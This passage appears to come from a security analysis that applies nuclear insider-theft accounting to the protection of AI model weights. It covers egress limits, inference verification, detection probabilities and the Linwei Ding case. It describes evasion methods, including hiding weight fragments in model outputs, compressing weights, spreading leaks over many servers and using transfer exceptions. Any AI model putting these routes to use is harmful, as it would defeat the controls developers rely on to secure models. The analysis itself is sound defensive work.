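Durán then models the item's route out of the plant, with one daily accounting check in the storage area and another on the rest of the site. Guards and colleagues have three opportunities to spot the thief: when he takes the item, when he moves it across the site and when he drives out. The probability of spotting him is 0.02 at each point in normal operation, but rises to 0.50 at the last two once a check has revealed the loss. Without any accounting checks, they would catch him 5.9 percent of the time.

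She varies how long the insider waits at each stage. The table gives the chance that the theft has been detected by the time the item leaves, if the first accounting check has a 0.02 chance of detecting it.

| Days in storage area | Days on rest of site | Complete dependence | High | Moderate | Low | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 1 to 30 | 7.8% | 9.6% | 16.5% | 24.3% | 32.9% |
| 1 to 30 | 1 to 30 | 7.8% | 9.6% | 17.7% | 30.0% | 47.1% |
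| 1 to 90 | 1 to 30 | 7.8% | 9.6% | 18.0% | 34.1% | 67.4% |
| 1 to 5 | exactly 5 | 7.8% | 9.6% | 14.2% | 16.6% | 18.2% |
| 1 to 5 | exactly 30 | 7.8% | 9.6% | 18.1% | 31.9% | 50.7% |

If the checks are independent, extending the maximum length of the theft from ten days to 120 raises the plant's chance of detecting it from 18 to 67 percent. If the checks are highly dependent, the chance is 9.6 percent in both cases, so forcing thieves to take longer gains the plant little unless it also changes who does the checking or how.

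Making a quick theft impossible also helps. In both the first and last rows, the theft can take up to 35 days, but in the last row it takes at least 31. With independent checks, this raises the plant's chance of detecting the theft before it is complete from 33 to 51 percent.

If the first check has a 0.50 chance of detection, the plant detects the theft about 53 percent of the time with complete dependence, and at least 94 percent of the time with moderate dependence or less. If the first check has a 0.99 chance, the plant detects the theft at least 99 percent of the time on every timeline.

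A fast thief can still defeat good checks. Durán gives the plant a more realistic set of six accounting checks, done at intervals from a day to a year. When the thief spends up to 5 days in the storage area and up to 30 elsewhere on the site, the checks detect the theft in 99.9 percent of cases. She then assumes that the thief has a given chance each day of a good opportunity to move the item on. If that chance is 20 percent, the checks detect the theft about 90 percent of the time (her table prints 0.996, but its components add up to 0.896). At 50 percent, the detection rate falls to 52 percent, and at 80 percent, when the thief usually moves the item on within a day, it falls to 15 percent.

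### When the thief does the checking

So far the thief has had access to the material but not to the checks. Durán also considers an insider who himself carries out two of the six checks, a review of the day's planned work and a daily administrative check. The insider reports that everything is in order, so neither check can detect the theft. In these cases he moves the item out of the storage area within 5 days and off the site within another 5.

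| Who does the two daily checks | Plant recovers the item | Plant knows, but the item is gone | Plant doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| One honest employee does both | 74.6% | 24.5% | 0.9% |
| The thief does both | 58.3% | 27.2% | 14.5% |
| The thief does one, an honest colleague the other | 74.3% | 24.8% | 0.9% |

By doing both checks, the thief makes an unnoticed theft about sixteen times as likely. The first check he doesn't control comes on day 3, when someone else compares the forms that record the plant's material. This check has a 95 percent chance of detecting the loss, but there is a 40 percent chance that the item has already left the storage area. The plant therefore has a 57 percent chance (0.95 × 0.6) of detecting the loss while the item is still in the storage area.

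The plant still detects this theft 85.5 percent of the time, but only because someone else compares the forms. If the thief also compared them, no accounting check would detect the loss in the first ten days, and the plant would have only the 5.9 percent chance that somebody sees him. Oak Ridge National Laboratory warns of the same problem when an insider takes the inventory or keeps the records. Repeating a check that has no chance of detecting the theft doesn't help, however long the theft lasts.

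An insider with enough authority can also control what happens after an alarm. In Durán's example, the thief is the material control manager, and the custodian of the material in the processing building reports directly to him. The custodian would probably report a shortage to the thief first. The IAEA recommends that plants write their response procedures to assume that someone involved in the response could be an adversary. Reports of a loss should therefore also go to someone outside the department that handles the material.

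### Dividing the work

Separation of duties means splitting up a job so that no one person has enough access, authority or knowledge to steal and conceal the theft. One employee might handle the powder, another weigh it and a third keep the books. In Durán's results, giving just one of the two daily checks to an honest colleague restores the plant's original level of protection. The colleague only has to look for the item and report what he finds, even if he suspects no one.

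Separating the duties would not necessarily have caught Smirnov, who stayed within the plant's allowance for losses. An honest bookkeeper would have seen an acceptable loss and had no reason to object. The separation would have helped only if someone had also compared the allowance with what the process really lost.

The two-person rule works at an earlier stage, by putting a witness in the room when the thief takes the material. According to the IAEA, both people need to be authorized and knowledgeable, with a clear view of each other and of the material. Each must also be able to recognize an incorrect procedure and report it in time, so a clerk who doesn't know how much powder a sample should contain is a poor witness.

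The same two people may also stop paying attention to each other. The IAEA mentions long friendship as a cause of complacency and recommends rotating the members of each pair whenever possible. The handbook gives a 50 percent chance of missing an error when checking a partner's work, which allows a rough estimate of how much rotation helps. If a thief made 25 removals in front of the same partner, with high dependence between one day and the next, the partner would notice at least one about 71 percent of the time. With a different, equally attentive partner each time, the chance would be almost 100 percent. The 50 percent figure wasn't meant for theft, so only the difference between the two results is informative.

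Both measures fail if the people who are supposed to check each other collude. If the thief recruits the colleague who does the second daily check, the chance that the plant never notices the theft rises from 0.9 percent back to 14.5 percent. The IAEA admits that it is hard to develop enough scenarios for collusion, because insiders with different access, authority and knowledge can combine in so many ways. A plant with 50 employees has 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 groups of three. The guide suggests evaluating the measures that make collusion harder, such as surveillance and dividing up access, instead of analysing every combination.

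Recruiting a partner is risky for the thief. Someone he approaches may report him before he has stolen anything, and a slow theft requires the partner to stay silent for months. Dividing duties among more people helps even against collusion, because the thief has to approach more of them. It helps much less if one person can order the others to sign off.

### What late detection still achieves

It is best to detect a theft before the thief has taken the quantity he wants, but later detection can still limit the damage. If an embezzler has no fixed goal, catching him a month earlier saves his employer a month's losses. The same applies to a nuclear thief who, like Smirnov, keeps stealing past his original goal.

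The plant may also get the material back. The IAEA counts locating and recovering material among the purposes of protective measures, alongside detecting and delaying the thief. Russian police caught Smirnov after he had completed his theft but before he had found a buyer. Searchers have an even better chance of recovering the material if the thief hides his portions inside the plant.

Better accounting alone can't guarantee recovery. Even when Durán's accounting checks have a 99 percent chance of detection, the plant recovers the item only about 75 percent of the time. In nearly all the other cases, staff know the item is missing but fail to find it, because they have two chances to spot it on its way out and each succeeds half the time. If each succeeded 80 percent of the time, the plant would recover the item in about 96 percent of cases. Once the accounts are this good, spending more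 on searches would improve recovery more than spending more on accounting.

Late detection can also help identify the thief, if the plant has kept the right records. The IAEA recommends using access records, tracking data and video footage to draw up a list of suspects. Repeated thefts can narrow that list further than a single theft. Suppose 40 people can enter a room, and each is there on half of working days. After one loss on a known day, about 20 innocent people remain under suspicion. After five such losses, only about one remains, assuming that people's schedules are unrelated. But an inventory that dates each loss only to a month barely shortens the list, because all 40 people were probably in the room at some point that month.

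According to paragraph 2.12 of the IAEA guide, even a non-violent insider who is willing to risk detection would probably stop if the chance of being identified were high. If a plant detects 90 percent of slow thefts but identifies the thief in only 10 percent of those cases, the overall chance of identification is 9 percent. If another plant detects only half of slow thefts but identifies the thief in 60 percent of those cases, the chance is 30 percent. The second plant should therefore deter such an insider better, even though it misses far more thefts.

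The guide presents this as a likely pattern of behaviour and cites no data for it. Smirnov's case doesn't test it, since he met no effective check that could have identified him. If the IAEA is right, staff need to know that the plant records who went where and punishes deliberate violations. The guide says both may deter insiders. A plant that repeatedly finds losses but never identifies who caused them may even encourage a thief to continue.

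## Where the comparison with model weights holds and fails

Two premises of the nuclear approach apply well to AI developers: weights are bulky enough that a thief may have to take them in portions, and the people best placed to steal them have authorized access. Because of the first, someone has to keep a running total of the data that leaves. Stocktaking does not work for weights, because copying them leaves the originals in place.

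### Size and authorized access

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider a thief who controls the servers that answer users' requests and hides pieces of the weights in the answers. In their view, the defender's two main advantages are that the weights are large and that the servers' work is largely predictable, because they mostly multiply matrices and send text. The thief's main advantage is that the service has to send out a lot of data anyway, often hundreds of gigabytes a day.

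A model's size works like the goal quantity for uranium. A thief who takes 5 gigabytes a day needs 200 days to copy a one-terabyte model. If the developer can tell the stolen data from ordinary traffic, an alarm set at 50 gigabytes in a single day never detects him, but an alarm set at a running total of 50 gigabytes goes off on day ten, when he has 5 percent of the model.

However, the size of the weights slows a thief only if something limits how fast he can send data. A terabyte passes through a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes. A developer that wants the size of its weights to help protect them therefore needs an egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave in a given time.

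Insiders pose much the same problem for model weights as for nuclear material. A researcher who loads the weights for experiments legitimately passes the outer layers of security, and copying the weights may look like part of the job. Rinberg and colleagues assume an even stronger thief, who fully controls the server and has an outside accomplice to send queries and collect the answers. But they also assume that he can't alter the logs or the separate server that checks the answers. Nuclear accounting likewise depends on checks that the thief doesn't control.

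### What copying changes

If a developer has registered 40 copies of a model, staff will still find 40 copies after a theft. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, will show that each is intact. The inventory difference is zero whether the thief took nothing, half the model or all of it. In the combined formula, Pi is therefore zero for every inventory, as it was at Podolsk, even if the staff are honest and careful. Counting more often or over smaller areas doesn't make detection more likely.

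Recovery is also much less useful for weights. When Russian police took Leonid Smirnov's bag, nobody else could still have the uranium in it. Police who seize a disk of weights can't know whether the thief has made other copies, and he can supply any number of buyers from a single theft. A nuclear plant that detects a theft late may still get its material back, but an AI developer can't rely on recovery, so it matters more to detect the theft before the thief has a complete copy.

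Several thieves can combine what they take, whether it is uranium or model weights, but with weights the parts have to be different. Every stolen gram of HEU adds to the total, whereas two thieves who copy the same half of a model still have only half a model. The parts also have to come from the same version, because further training changes the weights. If a developer replaces a model and deletes the old one in the middle of a theft, the thief may be left with a partial copy that he can never complete, whereas a nuclear plant has no comparable way to make uranium that has already been stolen less useful.

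But many servers run the same version, so a thief who controls enough of them can easily meet both conditions. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of 10,000 servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, that is only 100 megabytes per server. The developer would learn very little from separate totals for each server or employee, so it has to add them together.

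The goal quantity is also less certain than it is for uranium. American regulations give nuclear plants a figure, five formula kilograms, but no such standard exists for weights. Rinberg and colleagues count a theft as successful only if the thief recovers every bit, and they assume the weights can't be compressed. But a thief may accept a less exact copy. Engineers often store each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory but lowers quality somewhat. At 5 gigabytes a day, a copy a quarter of the original size would take 50 days to steal instead of 200. If compression improves during the theft, the goal shrinks further. Developers should therefore set their alarms by the smallest copy that would still be useful, which may be much smaller than the original.

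### Counting reads and outflows

Since the stock never changes, a developer has to keep accounts of what people and programs do with it. Reads are the occasions on which someone opens the weights or copies part of them. Outflows are data that leave the protected system. The closest equivalent of the inventory difference would be

unexplained outflow = data sent out − data that approved uses account for

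The developer can do the same calculation for reads.

Computers count bytes exactly, so records of reads of model weights don't have the errors that drifting scales and powder stuck in pipes cause in nuclear accounts. The uncertainty is over which reads were legitimate. If 1,000 servers each reload a one-terabyte model once a week, the approved reads total 1,000 terabytes, and a thief who reads the whole model once adds only 0.1 percent. If poor record-keeping already leaves 0.1 percent of reads unexplained in a normal week, the theft only doubles a figure that staff are used to ignoring. Recording the user, purpose and destination of every read would reduce the unexplained share, roughly as accurate weighing reduces the amount of powder unaccounted for.

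Outflows are harder to judge when the thief hides weights in ordinary answers, since the number of bytes sent may be normal. The byte count then gives only an upper limit on how much leaked. To lower that limit, the developer has to examine the answers, for example through inference verification, which re-runs the model on logged requests.

The developer has one advantage over a nuclear accountant, who starts a new tally after every inventory. A developer can keep adding up unexplained reads and outflows from the day a model version is finished until it is no longer worth stealing.

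### Fast, intermediate and slow exfiltration

Rinberg and colleagues divide exfiltration into three regimes by how long it takes. Fast exfiltration is over before people can intervene. Intermediate exfiltration takes days or weeks, so a security team may detect it and respond. Slow exfiltration takes months or years, by which time the stolen model may have lost its value.

The IAEA distinguishes abrupt from protracted theft by the number of acts, whereas the three regimes depend on time, so the two classifications don't match exactly. When 10,000 servers leak at once, each makes a small removal, but the security team effectively faces an abrupt theft, as guards would if a man robbed five rooms in one night. If the copying takes 13 minutes and the team needs an hour to respond, the path has no critical detection point, and only an automatic measure can act in time.

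Intermediate exfiltration resembles a protracted theft that the plant has time to stop. If the thief needs 14 days and the team needs two days to investigate and cut off his access, any alarm in the first 12 days comes early enough to stop him. The calculation is the same as for a goal quantity of uranium, but measured in days instead of months.

Slow exfiltration of model weights is also protracted theft, but the thief faces an additional deadline because the model becomes outdated. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so the powder Smirnov stole would have been just as useful decades later, and a nuclear thief can take material in portions as small as he likes without reducing its value. Someone who copies weights more slowly ends up with an older model, which gives him a reason to take larger portions that are easier to detect.

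Rinberg and colleagues argue that any detection scheme forces the thief either to risk being caught or to steal more slowly than the scheme can detect. They estimate that their own scheme would extend the theft of a one-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200 days, if the service sends out about a terabyte a day. With ten times as much traffic, the theft would take only about 20 days if the smallest share of traffic the scheme could detect stayed the same.

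### Whether a slow theft yields a worthless model

The claim that a slow enough theft is pointless depends on how quickly models lose their value. One way to judge this is by how soon an equally capable open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) appears. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, based on an index that combines results from many benchmarks. It had earlier estimated three months.

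OpenAI's GPT-5, which scores 150.0 on the index, illustrates the claim. The company released it on 7 August 2025, so a 200-day theft that began that day would have ended on 23 February 2026. By then Google had released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scores 156.6, and the Chinese company Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K2.5, which scores 148.2. These scores have margins of error of several points, so the thief would have spent more than six months copying a model barely distinguishable on the index from one that was free to download. In April 2026 Moonshot published Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6.

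But four months may be an underestimate. Epoch AI puts the average gap at 8 points and compares it to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. *How far behind are open models*, which compares public benchmarks with private ones, also suggests that the lag is almost twice as long as the public ones show. The lag varies by skill as well. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities and about 7 months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photos.

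The table shows how long a thief would have a complete copy before an open-weight equivalent appeared. A negative number means the equivalent appeared before the copy was complete.

| Theft | 4-month lag | 7-month lag | 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day, from release | 4 months | 7 months | 8 months |
| 50 days, from release | 2.4 months | 5.4 months | 6.4 months |
| 200 days, from release | −2.6 months | 0.4 months | 1.4 months |
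| 200 days, from three months before release | 0.4 months | 3.4 months | 4.4 months |
| One year, from release | −8 months | −5 months | −4 months |

On any of these estimates, a thief who takes a year to steal a newly released model gains nothing. A 200-day theft could be worthwhile or not, depending on small changes in the assumptions.

Starting a theft before release makes a clear difference, because the lag between closed and open models is measured from the day the closed model comes out. A developer may use a model internally for months, during which nobody outside can say when an open equivalent will appear. It may never appear if the companies that now publish their weights stop doing so. Even for released models, the lag can be measured only for levels of performance that open models have already reached. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in June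 that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the article's index, while the strongest closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, and nobody could yet say how long an open model would take to reach that score.

An older model can also still be dangerous. If it can help a criminal break into computer systems in January, it can probably still do so in August, even if newer models are better at it by then. Stealing it adds little harm only if the criminal could get the same help elsewhere. Average performance across many skills is a poor measure of this, because open models may match the stolen model overall but be worse at the skill he wants. This is a practical concern because open models lag further behind in cyber capabilities than they do overall.

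The owner may also keep the model in service long after better ones appear. Someone with a private copy can search it for weaknesses without the owner noticing, then use them to attack products that still run on the model. If the model stays in service for two years, a thief who finishes copying it after 200 days has about 17 months left to find and use such weaknesses.

The obsolescence argument is therefore strongest against a competitor who wants a good general-purpose model, since he can usually download one or wait for one. It is much weaker for unreleased models and for those with a dangerous skill that open models lack. Rinberg and colleagues claim only that slow leakage "may" make the stolen model worthless, and the data support that claim.

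### Linwei Ding at Google, 2022–2023

Linwei Ding's theft from Google partly tests the analogy. Ding was an engineer who worked on the software for the company's AI data centres and was authorized to see the relevant secrets. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued periodically until 2 May 2023. He took more than 1,000 unique files, an average of about 20 a week. In the IAEA's terms, he was an active, non-violent insider who committed a protracted theft.

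Accounts differ on how much he took. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement of the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, describes more than 2,000 pages of confidential information containing trade secrets. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors cited more than 500 files at the trial. The two figures may cover different sets of documents.

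Google already kept the kind of records an outflow account needs. It logged employees' network activity, including file transfers, and monitored certain data transfers. Ding copied the files' contents into a note-taking program and converted them to PDFs before uploading them, which helped him evade immediate detection, according to the indictment. The logs recorded the uploads, but nobody recognized them as theft.

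Google did detect a later upload. Ding sent more files to a second personal account around 2 December 2023, while he was in China. By 8 December, a Google investigator was questioning him. Ding said he had uploaded the files because he wanted evidence of his work, and that he had no plans to leave Google. He also signed an affidavit stating that he had destroyed every copy of non-public information in his possession. The indictment does not mention any search of his earlier activity at that point.

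He resigned on 26 December. Three days later Google learned that he had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up. Staff then searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023, 19 months after the first upload and nearly eight months after the last in that series. FBI agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

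The investigators seem to have mistakenly judged one act without adding up what he had already uploaded. If they had searched the logs on 8 December, they could have found the earlier uploads three weeks sooner. An alarm set at 100 confidential files per employee would have gone off after about five weeks, if he had uploaded at a steady pace and the software could still recognize the files after he converted them.

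Once Google searched the logs, it learned far more than a nuclear plant's operators learn from an inventory difference. The transfer records pointed to one employee and showed when he had made each upload.

The case also shows why a developer can't count on recovering copies. In January 2024, the FBI found more than 1,000 confidential files in Ding's first account, after he had sworn in an affidavit that he had no copies left. According to the verdict announcement, he also downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which would be after he signed the affidavit.

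On 29 January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of the espionage charges. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that the judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 he wanted to "make money off the Chinese government". Ding apparently developed his plans after most of the copying, much as Smirnov stole uranium before he had a buyer.

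The trade-secret convictions stand, although Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to 12 months less a day in prison, NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports.

Ding took documents about chips, data centres and software, not weights, so his case doesn't show whether the size of a model's weights would have stopped him. At about 3,000 characters a page, 2,000 pages contain roughly 6 megabytes of text. At that rate, he would have needed more than 150,000 years to copy a one-terabyte model. Even if his PDFs were 100 times larger than the plain text, he would have needed over 1,500 years. A thief who wants weights has to move far more data, which gives a developer that measures outflows a much better chance of noticing.

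### Secrets that fit in a conversation

For secrets like Ding's, size offers almost no protection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems as often compact and easy to transfer. They exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Weights, by contrast, are discrete files that a developer can keep on a few secured servers.

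A tally of outgoing data designed to catch theft of weights would therefore miss most thefts of insights. If a developer holds leaks to 5 gigabytes a day, stealing a one-terabyte model takes 200 days. The same 5 gigabytes could hold more than 300,000 five-page notes, any one of which might describe a valuable technique. A thief could get everything he needs by copying one note, which is smaller than any single portion of a slow theft of weights. He could also memorize the note and explain it to someone in person, leaving no transfer to record.

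A rival who steals these insights could save years of work. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to make them, so a thief may still learn something useful from a stolen model after newer models have overtaken it.

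Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalization the central principle for protecting insights, limiting how many people and systems have each piece of information and how many people know the whole. Nuclear plants similarly divide up access, authority and knowledge, but there knowledge mainly helps an insider steal nuclear material. At an AI developer, the knowledge itself may be what the thief wants, and researchers need much of it to do their jobs. The strictest measures in the RAND framework include isolated facilities and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication, which would disrupt daily work much more than guarding a set of files.

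## Limits on how much data can leave

A developer setting an egress limit has to decide which data to count, where to measure them and over what period. The strictest kind of limit counts every bit that leaves the data centre holding the weights, whatever the bits contain. A cap per second or per day only slows a thief down, but a cap on the total over the model's lifetime can prevent the thief from ever completing a copy.

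A cap on outgoing data is easier to verify than software that searches the traffic for stolen weights. The software has to tell weights from ordinary answers, and a thief who controls the servers may be able to fool it or switch it off. A meter on the outgoing cable only has to measure how much data passes through, and an auditor can test it by sending a known amount and checking the reading.

### The 2024 proposal

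*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 blog post by Greenblatt for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes capping the total data a model's servers send out over the model's lifetime, ideally below the size of the weights. With a cap that low, even a thief who controlled every server could not send out a complete copy. Greenblatt doesn't claim to have invented the idea and expects that specialists already know it.

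The proposed data centre has thick walls and a single entrance for people, power and cables. Splitters on the outgoing fibre feed several separate meters, which have no internet connection and show their totals on a screen. Some of the meters would come from unusual manufacturing processes, in case someone has tampered with the standard hardware. If a thief has a 10 percent chance of defeating each of two meters, he has a 1 percent chance of defeating both, provided the meters share no weakness. Even if every meter failed, the cable would be too slow to carry the weights out quickly.

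Whether such a cap is practical depends on how much text a model outputs compared with its size. Greenblatt imagines a future 100-terabyte model that writes a short book of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each of 8 billion people. If each token takes up only 0.1 bits when sent out, the output totals 10 terabytes, a tenth of the model's size.

The figure of 0.1 bits per token is optimistic. To reach it, the developer would put a weaker model, whose theft it could tolerate, on both sides of the boundary. The servers would then need to send only what the weaker model failed to predict. In a small experiment with this method, Redwood Research got below 1 bit per token but thought that 0.1 would probably require further measures. At 1 bit per token, the books would take up 100 terabytes, as much as the model itself. The comparison depends just as much on the model's assumed size.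 If the model were one terabyte, the books would be ten times as large as the weights even at 0.1 bits per token.

Greenblatt, who says he isn't a security expert, guesses there is about a 25 percent chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to break into the building. His guess is about 60 percent for the weaker claim that compressing answers and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defence.

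### What Anthropic has adopted

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced egress limits in May 2025. They were part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons, including biological ones. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the secure environments that hold the weights. Security systems can block unusually heavy traffic.

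The company expects to lower the limits until a thief would find it very difficult to get the weights out undetected, even if he has otherwise deeply compromised its systems. This is the aim of timely detection, with a slow connection delaying the thief instead of a thick wall. Anthropic's fuller account, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), calls the limits an experimental control and doesn't state the permitted rate. It reports one immediate benefit, that staff had to find out how data was leaving the company's internal systems before they could restrict it.

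Anthropic also requires an employee who needs access to the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get temporary permission from a second person. This resembles the two-person rule at a nuclear plant, except that the second person approves the access and doesn't necessarily watch what the employee does next.

The ASL-3 security standard covered "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process the weights. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request temporary access, and insiders working for or under pressure from a state. "Sophisticated" refers to a person's access rather than skill, so Leonid Smirnov would have been a sophisticated insider because he handled the uranium every day.

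According to the list of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company excluded both groups on 14 May 2025, the same month it activated the protections. Previously the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Two-person approval still applies directly to the excluded groups, and an egress limit slows down data whoever sends it. But Anthropic did not claim that its measures would be enough to stop these people, who are the employees best placed to steal weights.

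The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026 promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 but allows the specific measures to change. It therefore doesn't commit the company to an egress limit. It also recommends that when AI can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, developers guard against catastrophic harm even by insiders with maximal access, including the chief executive. This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone.

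Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) sets a more concrete goal for detecting insider threats. By 1 January 2027, the company wants to have central records of all its critical AI development activities and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people and other AI systems. A similar search at Google might have connected Linwei Ding's uploads months before anyone looked at them together.

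Anthropic has also considered air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside, as a step beyond egress limits. In May 2026 it doubted that they would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much they would slow down its staff, and it planned to start running some of the systems that answer requests in isolated environments soon. The May version of the project, recorded in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), included matching physical security, but the company gave priority to other work. Even an isolated system has to send its answers to users, so its outflow can be small but not zero.

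### How long it takes to copy one terabyte

The time a thief needs, in days, is

T = size of the model ÷ (daily outflow × hidden share)

The hidden share is the fraction of outgoing data that carries stolen weights. For a model of one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes:

| Daily outflow | All of it | 10 percent hidden | 1 percent hidden | 0.5 percent hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabytes | 10 days | 100 days | 1,000 days | 2,000 days |
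| 125 gigabytes | 8 days | 80 days | 800 days | 1,600 days |
| 1,000 gigabytes | 1 day | 10 days | 100 days | 200 days |
| 10,000 gigabytes | 2.4 hours | 1 day | 10 days | 20 days |

The rows for 125 and 1,000 gigabytes correspond to two readings of a figure in Rinberg and colleagues, "1000Gb of traffic per day". A lowercase b normally means bits, and a byte is eight bits. Their estimate of about one day without verification works only if they mean gigabytes. If they mean gigabits, the daily outflow is 125 gigabytes, and the theft takes eight days without verification and 1,600 days, more than four years, at a hidden share of 0.5 percent.

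A cap on outgoing traffic can turn an abrupt theft into a protracted one. Stealing 1,000 gigabytes takes about 13 minutes at ten gigabits per second, but a whole day on a connection capped at about 93 megabits per second. If the thief can use only 1 percent of the capped traffic, it takes more than three months.

### The chance of finishing undetected

The extra time protects the weights only if someone might notice the leak before the thief finishes. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, describe this with a simple model in which the defender has the same probability p of detecting the thief every day. His chance of completing a theft that takes T days is then

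(1 − p)ᵀ

| Daily chance of detection | 1 day | 30 days | 200 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 percent | 99.9% | 97% | 82% |
| 1 percent | 99% | 74% | 13% |
| 5 percent | 95% | 21% | less than 0.01% |

If a thief has a 1 percent chance of being detected each day, a limit on outgoing data that stretches the theft from one day to 200 cuts his chance of success from 99 to 13 percent. If there is no chance of detection, the limit only delays the loss, although a long enough delay may leave him with an outdated model.

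Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1 percent chance of detecting the theft on any given day, reasoning that a thief would adjust his activity to keep the chance low. At that rate, even a 200-day theft succeeds about four times in five. To have a 95 percent chance of catching the thief, a developer would need a daily detection rate of about 31 percent if the theft took eight days, but only 1.5 percent if it took 200. Slowing the thief down therefore makes him much easier to catch, but even the 1.5 percent rate is about fifteen times what Brown and colleagues assume.

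The security team's response time matters most when the theft is short. If the daily chance of detection is 5 percent and the theft takes eight days, a two-day delay in responding lowers the developer's chance of stopping the theft from 34 to 26 percent. The same delay makes little difference if the theft takes 200 days.

The weakest part of the model is its assumption that every check is independent, which the combined formula for nuclear theft also makes. Suppose the first day's check has a 1 percent chance of detecting the theft and later checks lose effectiveness at the rate that Durán's nuclear model calls moderate dependence. The developer's overall chance of detection then never rises above about 7 percent, compared with 87 percent after 200 days if the checks are independent. The model also doesn't make detection more likely when the thief is more active, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge.

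Compressing the weights before stealing them reduces T, and Brown and colleagues estimate that it could shorten some thefts from months to days. At a 1 percent daily chance of detection, cutting T from 200 days to 50 raises the thief's chance of success from 13 percent to about 60 percent.

### Large volumes of ordinary traffic

A cap on outgoing data can't be lower than the traffic customers need. Brown and colleagues assume a service with 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text. That comes to about 3 terabytes a day, three times the size of a one-terabyte model. If each user also receives one image a day, the total rises to about 153 terabytes. A thief who hid the model's weights in 1 percent of that traffic could steal the model in 16 hours, compared with 33 days for text alone.

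This is a serious objection to relying on a single cap around the whole service. As one remedy, Brown and colleagues suggest measuring and limiting transfers inside the system, closer to the weights. The servers running the language model would send only text to separate machines that produce images or speech, so the cap around the language model can be close to the volume of text. A developer that also wants to protect the weights of its image models needs another way to do so.

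The developer can also send less data. The user already has the question, so the servers needn't send it back. Redwood Research suggests also keeping the model's intermediate reasoning inside the data centre, along with any drafts it rejects before choosing an answer. These reductions leave a thief less room to smuggle data out, while customers still receive the same service.

A thief also can't easily use the whole outflow. If he replaced a large share of the answers with stolen data, customers would complain, and creating enough fake customers to receive the weights would leave a trail. If defenders cap the outflow at 1,000 gigabytes a day and can reliably hold the hidden share below 0.5 percent, stealing 1,000 gigabytes of weights would take at least 200 days, compared with one day under the cap alone.

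### Research, exceptions and other ways out

Staff sometimes have to move large amounts of data for their work, such as when researchers copy models between experiments or engineers install new versions in other data centres. Under a limit of 100 gigabytes a day, an approved copy of a one-terabyte model would take ten days, so staff would soon ask for exceptions.

Redwood Research suggests putting the researchers' machines in a neighbouring zone with its own limit on data leaving for the outside world. Much research data never has to leave the local network, so researchers could work at full speed inside it. The post also suggests moving finished models to other sites by physically carrying the weights under guard. Both ideas reduce the number of exceptions, but they would inconvenience researchers every day.

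The remaining exceptions are especially useful to an insider. Someone who can request a one-terabyte transfer, or approve one for a colleague, can remove in an hour what the cap was meant to hold back for months. Anthropic's 2025 report lists reducing exceptions and bypasses to its controls among the work still to do. Two-person approval helps only if the second person checks the destination and amount, and someone compares the amount approved with the amount transferred.

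A cap on network traffic also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk. The model used by Brown and colleagues leaves out insiders who can carry weights away, and Greenblatt's 25 percent estimate excludes thefts that bypass physical security. His design therefore includes searches at the exit and has maintenance staff work in groups of five who watch one another. A thief who has to carry a disk past these checks must again commit an abrupt theft, which is a real gain if the developer has guards and searches.

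Each additional site with a copy of the weights gives a thief another place to steal them from. A thief who can take 5 gigabytes a day undetected from each of five data centres can steal 1,000 gigabytes of weights in 40 days, instead of the 200 it would take from one. The developer therefore needs to limit the sites' combined outflow as well as the outflow from each site.

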